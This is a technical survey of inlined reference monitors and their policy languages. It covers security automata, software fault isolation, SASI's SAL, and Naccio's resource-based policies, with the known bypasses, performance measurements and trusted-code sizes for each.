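# Inlined reference monitors and their policy languages, from SASI and Polymer to AI agent harnesses

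## What an inlined reference monitor is

An inlined reference monitor is a set of security checks that a tool writes into a program before the program runs. Each check runs just before an action that the rules cover, such as opening a file or sending a message, and halts the program if the action would break a rule. The technique suits code that a person wants to run but has no reason to trust, such as a browser plug-in or a device driver from an unknown supplier. Researchers at Cornell University described a general version in 1999, and others have since built inlined monitors for Java programs, web pages and Android apps. Developers now place similar checks in and around AI agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools.

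The *target program* is the program under control, and the *rewriter* is the tool that inserts the checks into it. A *security policy* is the set of rules that the checks enforce. *Security-relevant events* are the actions a policy can refer to, from single machine instructions to calls to named routines.

### A rule that depends on the past

Someone who downloads a program might impose the rule "send no message after reading a file" to keep private files from leaving the machine. An ordinary list of permissions cannot express this rule, because it can only allow or forbid each action outright. If the list allows both reading and sending, the program can read a file and send its contents elsewhere. If it forbids sending, the program fails even when it is only checking for an update before reading any file.

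Whether a send is acceptable depends on what the program did earlier in the same run, so whatever enforces the rule needs some memory. Here it needs only one bit, which records whether the program has read a file yet.

### The reference monitor and its requirements

A component that sees every security-relevant event of a program, and can stop it before it happens, is a *reference monitor*. The concept comes from military computing. In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force studied how people with different security clearances could share one computer when one of them might be hostile and able to write programs. The panel's report, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

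- It must always be invoked. Security engineers call this *complete mediation*: every security-relevant event passes through the monitor.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the monitor can switch it off.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can establish that the other requirements hold.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system then in use. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to use a disk or a terminal, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the hardware's check was not always invoked. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to check, and testers had already broken into it more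 than once.

The requirement that a reference monitor be small persists as the advice to keep the *trusted computing base* (TCB) small. The TCB is all the software that must be correct for the policy to hold.

A monitor that halts every program at its first instruction could meet Anderson's requirements, but it would be useless. Rewriting must therefore also satisfy *transparency*, which requires that a program that already obeys the policy behave the same once it is monitored. Hamlen (2006), in *Security Policy Enforcement by Automated Program-Rewriting*, calls this condition completeness and pairs it with soundness, which requires that the rewriter's output always obey the policy.

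### The security automaton

For rules that depend on the past, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), supplied a precise notation. A *security automaton* is a state machine that reads a program's actions in order and rejects the first one that would break the policy. It consists of:

- a countable set *Q* of states, which record whatever matters about the past;
- a set *Q*₀ ⊆ *Q* of initial states;
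- a countable set *I* of input symbols, which stand for the events;
- a transition function δ: *Q* × *I* → 2^*Q*, which gives, for each state and event, the set of states that may come next.

The automaton keeps a set of current states *Q*′, which starts as *Q*₀. When it reads an event *s*, it replaces *Q*′ with the union of δ(*q*, *s*) over all *q* in *Q*′. If the result is empty, the automaton has no transition for that event and rejects the sequence. Otherwise it reads the next event, and it can continue this way forever.

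The automaton for the read-then-send rule needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in "no file read", where a FileRead event moves it to "file read" and every other event, including Send, leaves the state unchanged. In "file read", Send has no transition (δ(file read, Send) = ∅), and every other event leaves the state unchanged. The table shows the automaton's runs on the same three events in two different orders.

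| Sequence | After event 1 | After event 2 | After event 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send, FileRead, FileRead | {no file read} | {file read} | {file read} | accepted |
| FileRead, FileRead, Send | {file read} | {file read} | ∅ | rejected |

A monitor runs this automaton in step with the target, checking each action just before the target performs it. If a transition exists, the automaton takes it and the target proceeds. Otherwise, the monitor halts the target before it can send the message.

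The automaton captures the informal rule only if its Send symbol covers every way the target can send a message. Whoever writes the policy must still find all of those ways, and Schneider warns that some may lie deep inside the target.

### What watching can and cannot enforce

Schneider also proved that a monitor that can only watch a program and halt it can enforce no policies except *safety properties*, which are rules whose violation can be recognised at a definite point in a run and cannot be undone by what follows.

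The argument starts from the fact that such a monitor can use only the steps of the present run so far and the step about to come. It must therefore judge each run without comparing it with other possible runs of the program. It also cannot let a forbidden beginning pass on the grounds that later steps might correct it, because the program might stop at any moment. If a beginning breaks the policy, every continuation of it must count as breaking the policy too. Finally, a monitor that rejects a run must do so after a finite number of steps. Together, these conditions mean that the policy must be a safety property, which is defined as one where, for every forbidden run σ, there is some number *i* such that the first *i* steps of σ, followed by anything, are also forbidden.

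The online commerce rule that every customer who pays must receive the service falls outside the class. A monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything other than serving that customer, but it cannot make the seller act. If the seller takes the money and then does nothing, the monitor can't establish at any step that the rule has been irreparably broken, because the seller might still provide the service next.

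Monitors cannot enforce some safety properties, either. One example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for some resource. A violation happens at a definite moment, but halting the program does not stop the clock, so the monitor cannot prevent it. Halting does work if the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds. Hamlen adds that a monitor that can only terminate programs cannot enforce a rule against terminating. Schneider's class is thus an upper bound on what monitors can enforce, and *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, derives a tighter one.

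The limit also explains why the read-then-send rule is so blunt. The user wants nothing private to leak, which is an information-flow property: the messages would have been the same if the files had been different. A monitor can't check this because it depends on runs that never took place. It can only enforce a stricter rule that implies nothing leaks, and such a rule also stops a program that reads its own settings and then sends something harmless.

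Rewriting a program can enforce some policies that monitoring its execution cannot. In Hamlen's example, a program must behave as if a secret file did not exist. No monitor can determine in finite time whether the program complies, but a rewriter can change the program so that the directory listings it receives omit the file. An inlined reference monitor in the strict sense uses rewriting only to install its checks, so Schneider's limit on what monitors can enforce applies to it in full.

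### Three places for a monitor

Reference monitors have traditionally been part of the operating system. To open a file or use the network, a program must make a system call, which transfers control to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A check there adds little overhead because the transfer happens anyway. Memory hardware prevents the program from accessing the kernel's code or data.

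A monitor can also sit in a language runtime, the software that executes programs written in a language such as Java. Because the runtime handles the program's instructions, it can check calls between the program's own routines, which never reach the kernel. Schneider thought Java's virtual machine would be easy to extend this way. Interpreting instructions one at a time is slow, but compilation can recover much of the lost speed.

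The remaining place for the monitor is the target program's own code. The case for putting it there rests on two drawbacks of keeping monitor and target apart, described in *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies* (Erlingsson and Schneider, 1999). The first is the time spent on context switches. When the monitor has its own protected memory, the processor has to switch from the target to the monitor and back for every event that the policy covers. Measurements in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) indicate how much time this can take. On a workstation of the day, calling a routine inside the same program took 0.10 microseconds, while sending one byte to a program in separate memory and getting an answer took about 205 microseconds.

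The other drawback is that a kernel monitor handles only a limited set of events. It can act on system calls because they transfer control to the kernel, but a growing share of policies concern things that exist only inside an application. Schneider, Morrisett and Harper, in *A Language-Based Approach to Security*, point to Melissa and the Love Bug, two viruses that spread by email. Each hid a script in a message, and the mail program ran the script when the user opened the message. The script had all the user's privileges, so it could read the address book and mail out copies of itself. The kernel had no opportunity to step in between the opening of the message and the running of the script, so a more sophisticated kernel monitor would not have helped.

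An inlined check runs as part of the target program, so it needs no context switch, and it can refer to any instruction or internal routine that the rewriter can identify. The rewriter can also analyze the code in advance and leave out checks that could never fail.

In exchange, an inlined monitor must protect its checks from the program that contains them, whereas a separate monitor leaves that protection to the hardware. Erlingsson and Schneider require that the target be unable to change the variables that hold the automaton's state or get around the inserted code. It must also be unable to modify its own instructions or bring in new code that the rewriter never processed, since either would defeat the other protections. The rewriter becomes part of the TCB, because an error in it can leave an event unchecked. Working on compiled code at least keeps the compiler out of the TCB.

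### Software fault isolation, the direct ancestor

An earlier technique, *software fault isolation*, met this duty for one rule. Wahbe and colleagues designed it so that large applications could load extension modules from other suppliers without letting a faulty module overwrite the application's data. It gives each module one region of memory for its code and another for its data. All addresses within a region begin with the same bits. The module may write only to its data region and jump only within its code region, apart from a controlled set of exits.

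A tool enforces this by adding instructions before each write or jump whose destination can't be determined before the module runs. One version compares the leading bits of the address with the permitted ones and stops the module if they differ. A faster version, *sandboxing*, uses two added instructions to overwrite the leading bits with the permitted ones without comparing them first. A bad address then becomes an address in the module's own region, where the module can damage only itself.

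A hostile module might skip the added instructions by jumping directly to the write instruction. To make such a jump harmless, the tool reserves certain registers, the small storage slots inside the processor, for the inserted code, and every risky instruction takes its address from one of them. If a module jumps past the check, the register still holds an address that an earlier check made legal. When the application loads the module, a simple verifier rejects it if its code doesn't follow this pattern, so the application doesn't need to trust the compiler that inserted the instructions.

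Sandboxing slowed a collection of C programs by an average of 4.3 per cent, though one program on the workstation slowed by 12.4 per cent. These figures cover guarding writes and jumps only. Guarding reads as well raised the workstation average to 21.8 per cent. The researchers also tried the method on Postgres, a database that lets users add data types with their own code. The overhead of software isolation was between 1.7 and 5.7 per cent, depending on the query, compared with an estimated 19 to 39 per cent for separate memory spaces. The estimate assumed that programs communicated through the workstation's slow standard channel, so a faster one would have narrowed the gap.

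Software fault isolation enforces a single rule, which doesn't depend on what the program did earlier. Schneider observed that the same kind of editing could install any security automaton, and SASI, the system he built with Erlingsson, does so. For the read-then-send rule, the rewriter adds a variable, code before each file read that sets it, and code before each send that tests it. If the variable lies outside the region where the target may write, fault isolation keeps the target from resetting it. The rewriter must also control where the target can jump within its own code, because a program that jumps past the test to the send instruction can break the rule. Fault isolation alone doesn't need this control, since a module that skips an address check still ends up with a legal address.

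## SASI: automata compiled into x86 and Java code

SASI stands for Security Automata SFI Implementation, where SFI is software fault isolation. Erlingsson and Schneider built two prototypes. One rewrites the assembly language (a readable notation for machine instructions) that the C compiler gcc produces for Intel's x86 processors. The other rewrites Java *bytecode*, the typed, machine-independent code that a Java virtual machine runs.

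### The Security Automaton Language

Authors write their policies in the Security Automaton Language (SAL). A SAL policy is a finite list of states, and each state has a list of transitions. A transition consists of a condition on the next instruction and the state to enter if the condition holds. If no condition holds, the automaton rejects the instruction and the program halts. This is the read-then-send rule in SAL:

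```
start ::=
    !FileRead() -> start
    FileRead()  -> hasRead
;
hasRead ::=
    !Send() -> hasRead
;
```

The exclamation mark means "not". `FileRead` and `Send` are macros, which are abbreviations that the author defines at the top of the policy. SAL expands them fully before use, so a macro cannot refer to itself. For Java programs, the definition of `FileRead` takes two lines:

```
MethodCall(name) ::= op=="invokevirtual" && param[1]==name;
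FileRead() ::= MethodCall("java/io/FileInputStream/read()I");
```

Here `op` is the bytecode instruction about to run, `param` holds its operands, and `invokevirtual` is an instruction that calls a method. `FileRead` is therefore true when the next instruction calls the `read` method of `FileInputStream`. The ending `()I` means the method takes no arguments and returns an integer. The macro for `Send` has the same form but names the `write` method of a network class.

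The definition matches an exact method signature, so a policy author can easily leave a method out. `FileInputStream` has other `read` methods that fetch a block of data at once, and this definition doesn't cover them because their signatures differ. The definition works as an illustration, but to enforce the rule, the author would have to list every method that can read a file.

Conditions can also contain constants, variables, and C-style arithmetic and logical operators. SASI also supplies platform-specific functions. On x86, these return the next instruction's operation and operands, and define which addresses the program may read, write or jump to. On Java, they return the names of classes and methods, the types of a method's arguments, and the state of the virtual machine in which the instruction will run.

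### The four phases of rewriting

In principle, SASI's rewriter inserts a complete copy of the automaton before every instruction in the target. This would be too slow, but *partial evaluation* removes most of the copies. Partial evaluation performs in advance the parts of a computation whose inputs are already available and leaves the rest for run time. The instruction after each copy is available when SASI rewrites the target, and it is often enough to determine whether the automaton's conditions hold.

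Erlingsson and Schneider demonstrate the process on a three-instruction routine that squares a number. `mul` multiplies the number by itself, `push` puts the result on the stack (the memory where routines keep temporary values), and `ret` returns to the caller. The policy requires the routine to push exactly one value before it returns. The policy's automaton starts in state 0 (nothing pushed) and has three transitions: it stays in state 0 on any instruction except a push or a return, moves from state 0 to state 1 on a push, and stays in state 1 on any instruction except a push.

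The rewriter then works through four phases:

1. *Insert.* It places a copy of the automaton before each of the three instructions, which makes nine transitions in all.
2. *Evaluate.* It works out whether each transition's condition is true or false for the instruction that follows.
3. *Simplify.* It deletes the transitions whose condition is false. Five of the nine disappear.
4. *Compile.* It translates whatever remains into code.

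| Next instruction | Stay in 0 | Move from 0 to 1 | Stay in 1 | Code inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `mul` | true | false | true | none |
| `push` | false | true | false | if the state is 0, set it to 1; otherwise halt |
| `ret` | false | false | true | if the state is 0, halt |

Before `mul`, each state leads only to itself. The automaton can neither change state nor reject, so the multiplication needs no check.

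The saving is larger in an ordinary program under the read-then-send rule, where only file reads and sends need inserted code. Before a file read, the Java prototype inserts two instructions that store the number 1 in a state variable. It needs no test because the policy allows a read in both states and a read always leads to `hasRead`. Before a send, it inserts three instructions that load the variable, skip ahead if it is 0, and otherwise call a routine that halts the program.

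SASI leaves some redundant checks in place because its partial evaluator considers each instruction separately. For example, if the squaring routine can reach `ret` only by running straight through from the top, it has always pushed a value by then. The test before `ret` can never fail, but SASI keeps it. Erlingsson and Schneider decided against a wider analysis because they feared it would make the TCB larger and more complex.

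Other researchers accepted more analysis. Colcombet and Fradet (2000), in *Enforcing trace properties by program transformation*, analysed the program first and added run-time checks only where the analysis could not show they were unnecessary. A decade later Bodden, Lam and Hendren, in *Clara*, applied a series of increasingly precise analyses to monitors for Java, so that the monitor watches only the places the analyses could not prove safe.

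Thiemann (2003), in *Program specialization for execution monitoring*, noted that the SASI paper shows its partial evaluation by an example and gives no further details, and worked out a systematic version. It starts from an interpreter, a program that executes other programs step by step, and adds the monitor to it. Standard partial evaluation then specialises this interpreter to one target program, which produces the target with the monitor inlined. Thiemann proved the translation correct for a small functional language, which is much simpler than x86 or Java bytecode. The translation takes time proportional to *n* · *s*², where *n* is the size of the program and *s* the number of states in the automaton, and the size of its output is proportional to *n*. Thiemann also kept the analysis narrow, for much the same reason as Erlingsson and Schneider. At every function call, the translation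 discards what it has worked out about the automaton's state.

### How the x86 prototype protects its checks

To keep the target from resetting the state variable or skipping a check, the x86 prototype's rewriter puts a memory-protection automaton in front of every policy and compiles both into the target. The automaton allows reads and writes only at permitted addresses, and jumps, calls and returns only to destinations listed as valid.

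The list also prevents jumps into the middle of an instruction. Because x86 instructions vary in length, such a jump can make the processor treat the remaining bytes as a different instruction, one that no check precedes. The list contains only labels that gcc generated, and none of these lies inside an instruction.

Erlingsson and Schneider argue informally that the checks can protect themselves, even though this may seem circular. Suppose an instruction defeats the checks, and consider the first one to do so. It must be a write, a jump, a call or a return, since no other kind of instruction could do it. SASI placed a check immediately before every such instruction. Because nothing had defeated the checks yet, this check would have run as intended and halted the program. So no instruction can be the first to defeat the checks, which means that none can defeat them.

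The argument holds only if the checks describe the target accurately, and the checks rely on information from gcc. SASI assumes that the code does not modify itself, that it refers to variables and jump destinations only through gcc's labels, and that it behaves the same when extra instructions appear between its own. The last assumption matters for transparency, and Erlingsson and Schneider were pleasantly surprised that their changes did not break programs. They credit high-level languages, which keep programmers away from details such as the distance between two instructions.

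For speed, SASI also assumes that the `ebp` register points to a valid place in the stack, as gcc's convention requires. Programs compiled by gcc reach many of their local variables through `ebp`. SASI omits the checks on these accesses, which make up a significant fraction of the indirect memory accesses in such programs. Erlingsson and Schneider called this trade-off questionable because it enlarges the TCB, and they made it only to allow a fair comparison with a rival tool that relied on the same convention.

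Trusting the compiler with the stack turned out to be unsafe. In 2006 McCamant and Morrisett, in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture*, published a few lines of C that get past the x86 prototype. The code repeatedly calls `alloca`, a function that reserves space on the stack, but never uses the space. Each call moves the stack pointer, the register that marks the top of the stack, until it points near a location the attacker has chosen outside the program's own data. The code then calls an ordinary function, whose arguments overwrite that location. SASI permits the write because it assumes that the stack pointer always points to legal data. The attack doesn't depend on a bug in gcc. McCamant and Morrisett observe that compilers' safety guarantees are loosely specified and have exceptions. Their own tool blocks the attack by requiring a check on any changed stack pointer before the next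 jump.

### How the Java prototype protects its checks

Java bytecode is *type-safe*, meaning that its rules prevent a program from treating a number as a memory address or applying an operation to the wrong kind of value. The virtual machine verifies that bytecode follows these rules, so the Java prototype does not need a memory-protection automaton. The state variables' names and types prevent the target from accessing them. The rules also allow jumps only to labelled instructions, and the rewriter builds its checks without any labels that the target could jump to. Because the virtual machine verifies the bytecode itself, the compiler that produced it is not part of the TCB, whereas the checks in x86 SASI hold only if gcc is correct.

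Dynamic class loading and reflection, two features of Java, would undo this protection. Dynamic class loading lets a running program load more code, which the rewriter may never have processed. Reflection lets a program look up a method or variable by name while it runs, so it can call a method that does not appear in any of its instructions. Every policy for the Java prototype must therefore forbid both features, which excludes any program that depends on them. Reflection also caused difficulties for later Java monitors.

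### Measurements

For x86, Erlingsson and Schneider compared SASI with MiSFIT, a software fault isolation tool. Small (1997) developed MiSFIT, described in *A Tool for Constructing Safe Extensible C++ Systems*, to protect an experimental operating system from extensions written by its users. MiSFIT enforces the same memory protection as SASI's built-in automaton, so Erlingsson and Schneider used SASI with no further policy. They ran three test programs 30 times each on a 266 MHz Pentium II. The table gives the average run time as a multiple of the unmodified program's.

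| Program | Task | MiSFIT | SASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page-eviction hotlist | chooses which page of memory to discard | 2.378 | 3.643 |
| Logical log-structured disk | simulates a layer of disk management | 1.576 | 1.654 |
| MD5 | computes a checksum | 1.331 | 1.363 |

With SASI, the checksum took 2 per cent longer than with MiSFIT, the disk simulation 5 per cent longer and page eviction 53 per cent longer. The page-eviction program searches a linked list, so it reads memory constantly. In Small's own tests, on an older Pentium, that program ran at its normal speed when MiSFIT guarded only writes and calls, but took 3.2 times as long when MiSFIT guarded reads as well.

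Erlingsson and Schneider weren't discouraged by the gap, because MiSFIT enforces only one policy and optimises the code it adds. MiSFIT also uses sandboxing, which forces a bad address into the permitted region, while SASI halts the program. McCamant and Morrisett later compared the two approaches in their own tool and found that checking addresses instead of forcing them added an average of 12 per cent to the overhead of forcing on some realistic programs.

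Since every x86 policy includes the memory-protection automaton, these figures are a minimum. Any further rule a user wanted to enforce would add to them, and the comparison included none.

The Java experiment used a more realistic policy. Java's standard library called an access checker, the *Java Security Manager*, at fixed points, such as before opening a file. Erlingsson and Schneider rebuilt the Java 1.1 version for three of the library's packages in about four pages of SAL. Their automaton checked at the same points as the original and called the same functions to decide whether to allow an action. In small timing tests, the two versions showed no statistically significant difference in overhead.

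This shows that inlining adds no more overhead than calls that Java's developers wrote by hand. The test of SAL was limited, though, because the existing Java functions still made the decisions and the automaton only specified where to call them. The practical gain was that a SASI user could add a check by editing the policy, whereas moving the checks in the original implementation required a new release of Java.

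SASI could also be faster than the original Security Manager in some settings, because its rewriter can leave out checks that are bound to succeed, such as those on a component the user trusts. The Security Manager runs these checks anyway. Erlingsson and Schneider estimated that omitting them might make realistic programs up to four times as fast, but they did not measure the gain in SASI and based the estimate on measurements that Evans and Twyman had published for Naccio, a system whose policies govern abstract resources.

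### The size of the trusted code

SASI's own software is small enough for a person to read. Erlingsson and Schneider give approximate line counts for the parts that must be correct.

| Component | x86 | Java |
|---|---|---|
| SAL parser | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Partial evaluator | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| SAL compiler | 850 | 1,000 |
| x86 rewriter and analyser | 1,100 | – |
| Bytecode assembler | – | 3,300 |
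| Bytecode disassembler | – | 650 |
| Total | 5,150 | 8,150 |

The Java total is larger, but Erlingsson and Schneider argue that users already have to trust the assembler and disassembler in every Java virtual machine. Excluding those, the Java prototype adds about 4,200 lines. The x86 total leaves out gcc, and the `alloca` attack shows that this omission matters.

### Why neither prototype became a practical tool

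Erlingsson and Schneider concluded that neither prototype could become a practical tool. Their objections concerned the work of writing policies, not speed.

SAL can't store values. It keeps track of the past only through the current state, so a policy can record that a program has opened a file but not which file. Suppose a policy should let a program send messages only to the first server it contacted. It has to compare each later server's name with the first, but SAL can't store the first name as a string. The policy's author would have to encode the names some other way, in the extreme case with a separate state for every possible server.

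This limitation comes from SAL, since security automata may have infinitely many states. Schneider had also described a notation in which variables hold the automaton's state, and used it for an access-control policy that tracks a changing set of users, objects and rights. Erlingsson and Schneider expected that adding such typed variables to SAL would remove the limitation.

The other objection was that SASI's events were too low-level for some policies. SASI can check any instruction, so it can enforce rules such as a ban on dividing by zero, which contemporaries like Naccio could not because they added checks only at method calls. Erlingsson and Schneider had expected this power to be useful for application-specific policies, but found it hard to use. Such policies concern things like functions and windows, and x86 code doesn't explicitly represent even functions. A function call appears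 only as a sequence of instructions that follows the compiler's calling convention. A policy about calls therefore had to include a way of recognising those sequences, which was awkward and error-prone.

Rewriting the C++ source instead would have made functions visible but would also have added the C++ compiler to the TCB. Java bytecode avoids this tradeoff because it keeps the names and types of classes and methods in a form that a simple tool can verify. Erlingsson and Schneider therefore chose bytecode for their next toolkit, PoET, and replaced SAL with an easier-to-use policy language, PSLang.

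## Naccio: policies written over abstract resources

A SASI policy that restricts file reading has to list every library method that can read a file. Naccio, which David Evans and Andrew Twyman built at MIT around the same time, moves that list out of the policy. A Naccio policy refers to abstract events such as "write *n* bytes to a file", and a separate description, written once for each platform, records which library calls cause those events.

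Evans and Twyman, in *Flexible Policy-Directed Code Safety* (1999), expected experts to write most policies and ordinary users to pick one from a list. They thought policy authors could reasonably be expected to spend time learning a policy language, but not the details of every platform. Java's standard library alone has dozens of methods that can write to a file.

### Resources, properties and platforms

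Naccio divides the work into three layers:

- *Resource descriptions* list the operations a program can perform on files, network connections, windows and so on. Each operation has a name, some parameters and a line of English that specifies when it occurs. It contains no code and serves only as a place to attach checks.
- *Safety properties* attach checking code to those operations. A policy is a collection of properties.
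- The *platform interface* describes library methods in terms of resource operations. It consists of wrappers, which are short pieces of code that run around the original methods.

A policy author reads the resource descriptions, writes the properties and normally never looks at the platform interface.

The policy generator combines the three layers with the platform's library to produce a new copy of the library that contains the checks. The rewriter then makes the target program use this copy. On Java, it often only has to change where the virtual machine looks for library classes, leaving the target's own code unchanged. Most of Naccio's checks are therefore in the library that the target calls, but they still run inside the target's process and need the same protection as SASI's. Java's bytecode verifier provides much of this protection. It checks the target against the original library,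 so it rejects any program that names a method or variable that Naccio has added.

### A limit on bytes written

Suppose a user wants to let a program write at most a million bytes to files. In Naccio's language, with different names, the policy looks like this:

```
stateblock CountBytes
   addfield RFileSystem.total : int = 0;
   precode RFileSystem.write (f: RFile, n: int)
      total += n;

property ByteLimit (max: int)
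   requires CountBytes;
   check RFileSystem.write (f: RFile, n: int)
      if (total > max) violation ("Too many bytes.");

policy OneMillion
   ByteLimit (1000000)
```

`RFileSystem` stands for the whole file system and `RFile` for a single file. The state block adds a counter to the file system. The block's `precode` runs before any check on the same operation, so the total that `ByteLimit` tests already includes the bytes about to be written. Because the counter is separate from the check, other properties can use it too. A SAL policy would need a separate state for every possible total.

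Nothing in this policy mentions Java. The link comes from the platform interface, which has a wrapper like this one for `FileOutputStream`, a Java class that writes to files:

```
wrapper java.io.FileOutputStream
   state RFile target;

   wrapper void write (byte b[])
      if (target != null)
         RFileSystem.write (target, b.length);
      %%%
```

The variable `target` records which file the stream writes to. Other wrappers set it when the program creates the stream, and leave it empty if the stream leads somewhere else, such as the screen. The `%%%` marks the point where the original method runs. From the policy, the generator produces an ordinary Java class:

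```
public class RFileSystem {
   static long total = 0;
   public static void write (RFile f, long n) {
      total += n;
      if (total > 1000000)
         Check.policyViolation ("OneMillion",
            "ByteLimit", "Too many bytes.");
   }
}
```

It also renames the library's original `write` method and puts the wrapper in its place. If the target has written 999,990 bytes and tries to write 20 more, the wrapper calls `RFileSystem.write`, the total rises to 1,000,010, and the check fails before any of the 20 bytes reach the disk. Naccio then reports the violation in a dialog box, where the user can terminate the program or let it continue. If the user lets it continue, the limit has no effect. A different setting makes Naccio terminate the program without asking.

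Because this version counts bytes before the library writes them, a write that fails still uses up part of the allowance. Evans's doctoral thesis, *Policy-Directed Code Safety* (2000), splits the operation in two. Code attached to `preWrite` tests whether the new bytes would exceed the limit, and code attached to `postWrite` adds them to the total after the write. This can undercount, because if a method writes some of its data and then fails with an error, the code after the original call does not run unless the wrapper's author has provided for that case.

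### What the vocabulary can express

The read-then-send rule is easy to write in Naccio. A state block sets a flag on a `preRead` operation, and a property raises a violation if the flag is set when the program is about to send. The policy author can attach this check to `preSend`, a *group* of operations that covers both data sent over a connection and single packets sent without one.

Groups also help policy writers avoid the common mistake of forbidding one operation but not others with a similar effect. Evans gives the example of a property that forbids deleting files, which a program can evade by overwriting a file or by renaming another file to take its place. A check on the group `modifyExistingFile` covers all of these operations and any later added to the group.

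Policy writers can combine two properties so that violating either one violates the combined property, or weaken a property with a permission that overrides it. For example, a policy can ban changes to existing files but permit them in a directory of temporary files.

A policy can only use the information that an operation passes to it. `write` passes the file and the number of bytes but not the bytes themselves, so no policy built on it can stop a program from writing a password to disk. The Java version of Naccio also can't limit memory or processor time, because a program can use both without calling the library. Evans examined a published collection of hostile applets (small Java programs embedded in web pages) and argued that policies over the standard resources could restrain all of them except those that exhaust memory or the processor.

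A policy author who needs more can alter the platform interface. Evans did so for a policy that limits network bandwidth by splitting large transmissions into pieces and delaying them. This policy goes beyond what SASI could do, since it changes the program's behaviour instead of halting the program. But the author then has to repeat the change on every platform, which gives up the main benefit of abstract resources.

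### Wrapping only what a policy constrains

The platform interface describes far more methods than most policies need. To avoid slowing all of them down, the policy generator works out which operations matter. An operation matters if it could raise a violation, if it changes a variable used by another operation that could raise one, or if it has some other visible effect. The generator starts with no operations marked and goes through them repeatedly, marking those that meet the test, until a pass marks no new ones. It then applies a similar test to the wrappers.

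For the byte limit, the `write` operation can raise a violation, so the wrapper for Java's `write` method, which calls this operation, must stay. The wrappers that set `target` must also stay because the `write` wrapper reads it. Methods that read files need no wrapper and run unchanged. The results also help the policy's author find mistakes. If a policy should restrict file reading but the generator reports that `openRead` needs no code, the policy has a mistake.

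The Java Security Manager's checks, by contrast, ran whether or not the current policy needed them. Evans measured the overhead with a loop that called a very fast library method ten million times. Even with no manager installed, the loop ran 23 per cent slower than it did after he removed the test for one. With a manager whose checks did nothing, the loop took 2.16 times as long, whereas an empty Naccio check added 6 per cent.

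Ordinary programs do much more work between checks, so they slow down far less. For the archiving program tar, calling empty manager checks added up to 5 per cent overhead. But Evans and Twyman argue that this fixed overhead restricted which policies Java could support. The overhead was acceptable for slow actions such as opening a file, but not for fast, frequent ones such as writing a byte. The Java library consulted the manager when a program opened a file for writing but not when it then wrote to the file, so no manager could enforce the byte limit.

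### Measurements

Evans and Twyman generated six policies on a 300 MHz Pentium II.

| Policy | What it restricts | Operations implemented | Methods wrapped | Time to generate (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | nothing | 0 | 17 | 1:08 |
| LimitWrite | bytes written, changes to existing files | 3 | 30 | 1:59 |
| LimitNetwork | hosts, bandwidth, total data | 14 | 31 | 2:12 |
| Paranoid | both of the above, plus windows, threads and more | 51 | 130 | 5:08 |
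| JavaApplet | what Sun's HotJava browser denied to applets | 46 | 114 | 5:51 |
| TarCustom | anything tar should not need to do | 23 | 107 | 4:42 |

Even the Null policy wraps 17 methods, because every policy must control dynamic class loading and reflection. SASI has to forbid both outright, but Naccio can supply a rewritten class when a program loads one by name. It still blocks some other uses of the two features.

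An author has to wait this long only once per policy and can then apply the policy to any number of programs. Rewriting a program is a separate step, which the prototype performed at about 15 kilobytes of code per second. Evans and Twyman considered this too slow for most real uses but easy to improve.

TarCustom shows how precise a policy can be when its author knows what the program is for. It limits the number of bytes tar can write to a function of the number it has read, and lets tar read only files that the user has named. It also raises a violation when a user makes the common mistake of running `tar cf *`, which would otherwise replace the first file in the directory with an archive of all the others.

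Evans and Twyman enforced the applet policy with both Naccio and Java's Security Manager to compare their running speed. When tar archived 3,152 mostly small files, Naccio slowed it by 84 per cent and the Security Manager by 153 per cent. Naccio's LimitNetwork policy had almost no effect on tar's speed because tar never calls the network methods.

In a test that repeatedly opened a network connection and sent small blocks of data, Naccio was slightly slower than Java's Security Manager. Naccio had to create an abstract object to represent each connection, while the Security Manager used the existing Java object. The difference was small because the program spent most of its time sending data, which the applet policy doesn't restrict once a connection is open.

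The tar result is weaker evidence for Naccio's design than it seems. Evans repeated the comparison for his thesis with a newer version of Java, a faster machine and a smaller set of files, and found slowdowns of 70 per cent for Naccio and 250 per cent for Java. He traced Java's poor result to how it checked file names. For each file, tar triggered five checks, and the Security Manager worked out the file's full path again each time. Naccio worked it out once and stored it in the `RFile` object. Most of Naccio's advantage therefore came from storing the path, which a better-written Security Manager might also have done, and not from leaving out unnecessary checks.

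The thesis also tested two other programs, one that generates code for analysing text and one that copies files between servers. The overhead on both was around 2 per cent or less for every policy. Evans concluded that Naccio had no significant speed advantage for most policies and that its main benefit was the wider range of policies it could enforce.

### Writing a correct platform interface

Evans and Twyman presented policies as portable, and Twyman's version of Naccio for Windows programs was a test of that claim. Converting the policy generator to produce C instead of Java took a little over a week. Writing the platform interface took about two weeks but covered only some of the simple file operations, so the Windows prototype could enforce only policies about files. Evans estimated that a complete interface would take a skilled developer several months. The prototype also lacked the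 protections that stop a hostile program from bypassing the checks.

The resource descriptions had to change because Windows programs can look up file properties, such as creation time, that the original descriptions did not distinguish. Evans expected the descriptions to stabilize after one or two more platforms. His evidence supports the portability of simple file policies across two systems, once someone has done the work needed to support each platform.

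Mistakes in that work also do the most damage. When a program calls a wrapped library method, Naccio performs the checks that the wrapper specifies and then lets the method run unchecked, including any calls it makes to other library methods. If the wrapper omits something the method does, every policy on that platform has the same gap, and the user gets no warning.

Such a gap can arise in font loading. To find a font, Java's library looks up system settings that a policy may forbid the program to read. To prevent a false alarm, whoever writes the platform interface might wrap the font-loading method so that these lookups aren't reported. An attacker who could make the method look up something else would then escape the policy. Evans and Twyman point out that some versions of Java had a flaw of this sort, which let programs reach restricted information through font loading. They advise against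 wrapping a method unless the person writing the wrapper is certain how the method uses resources. Leaving it unwrapped is safer because Naccio then checks the calls inside it as if the program had made them directly.

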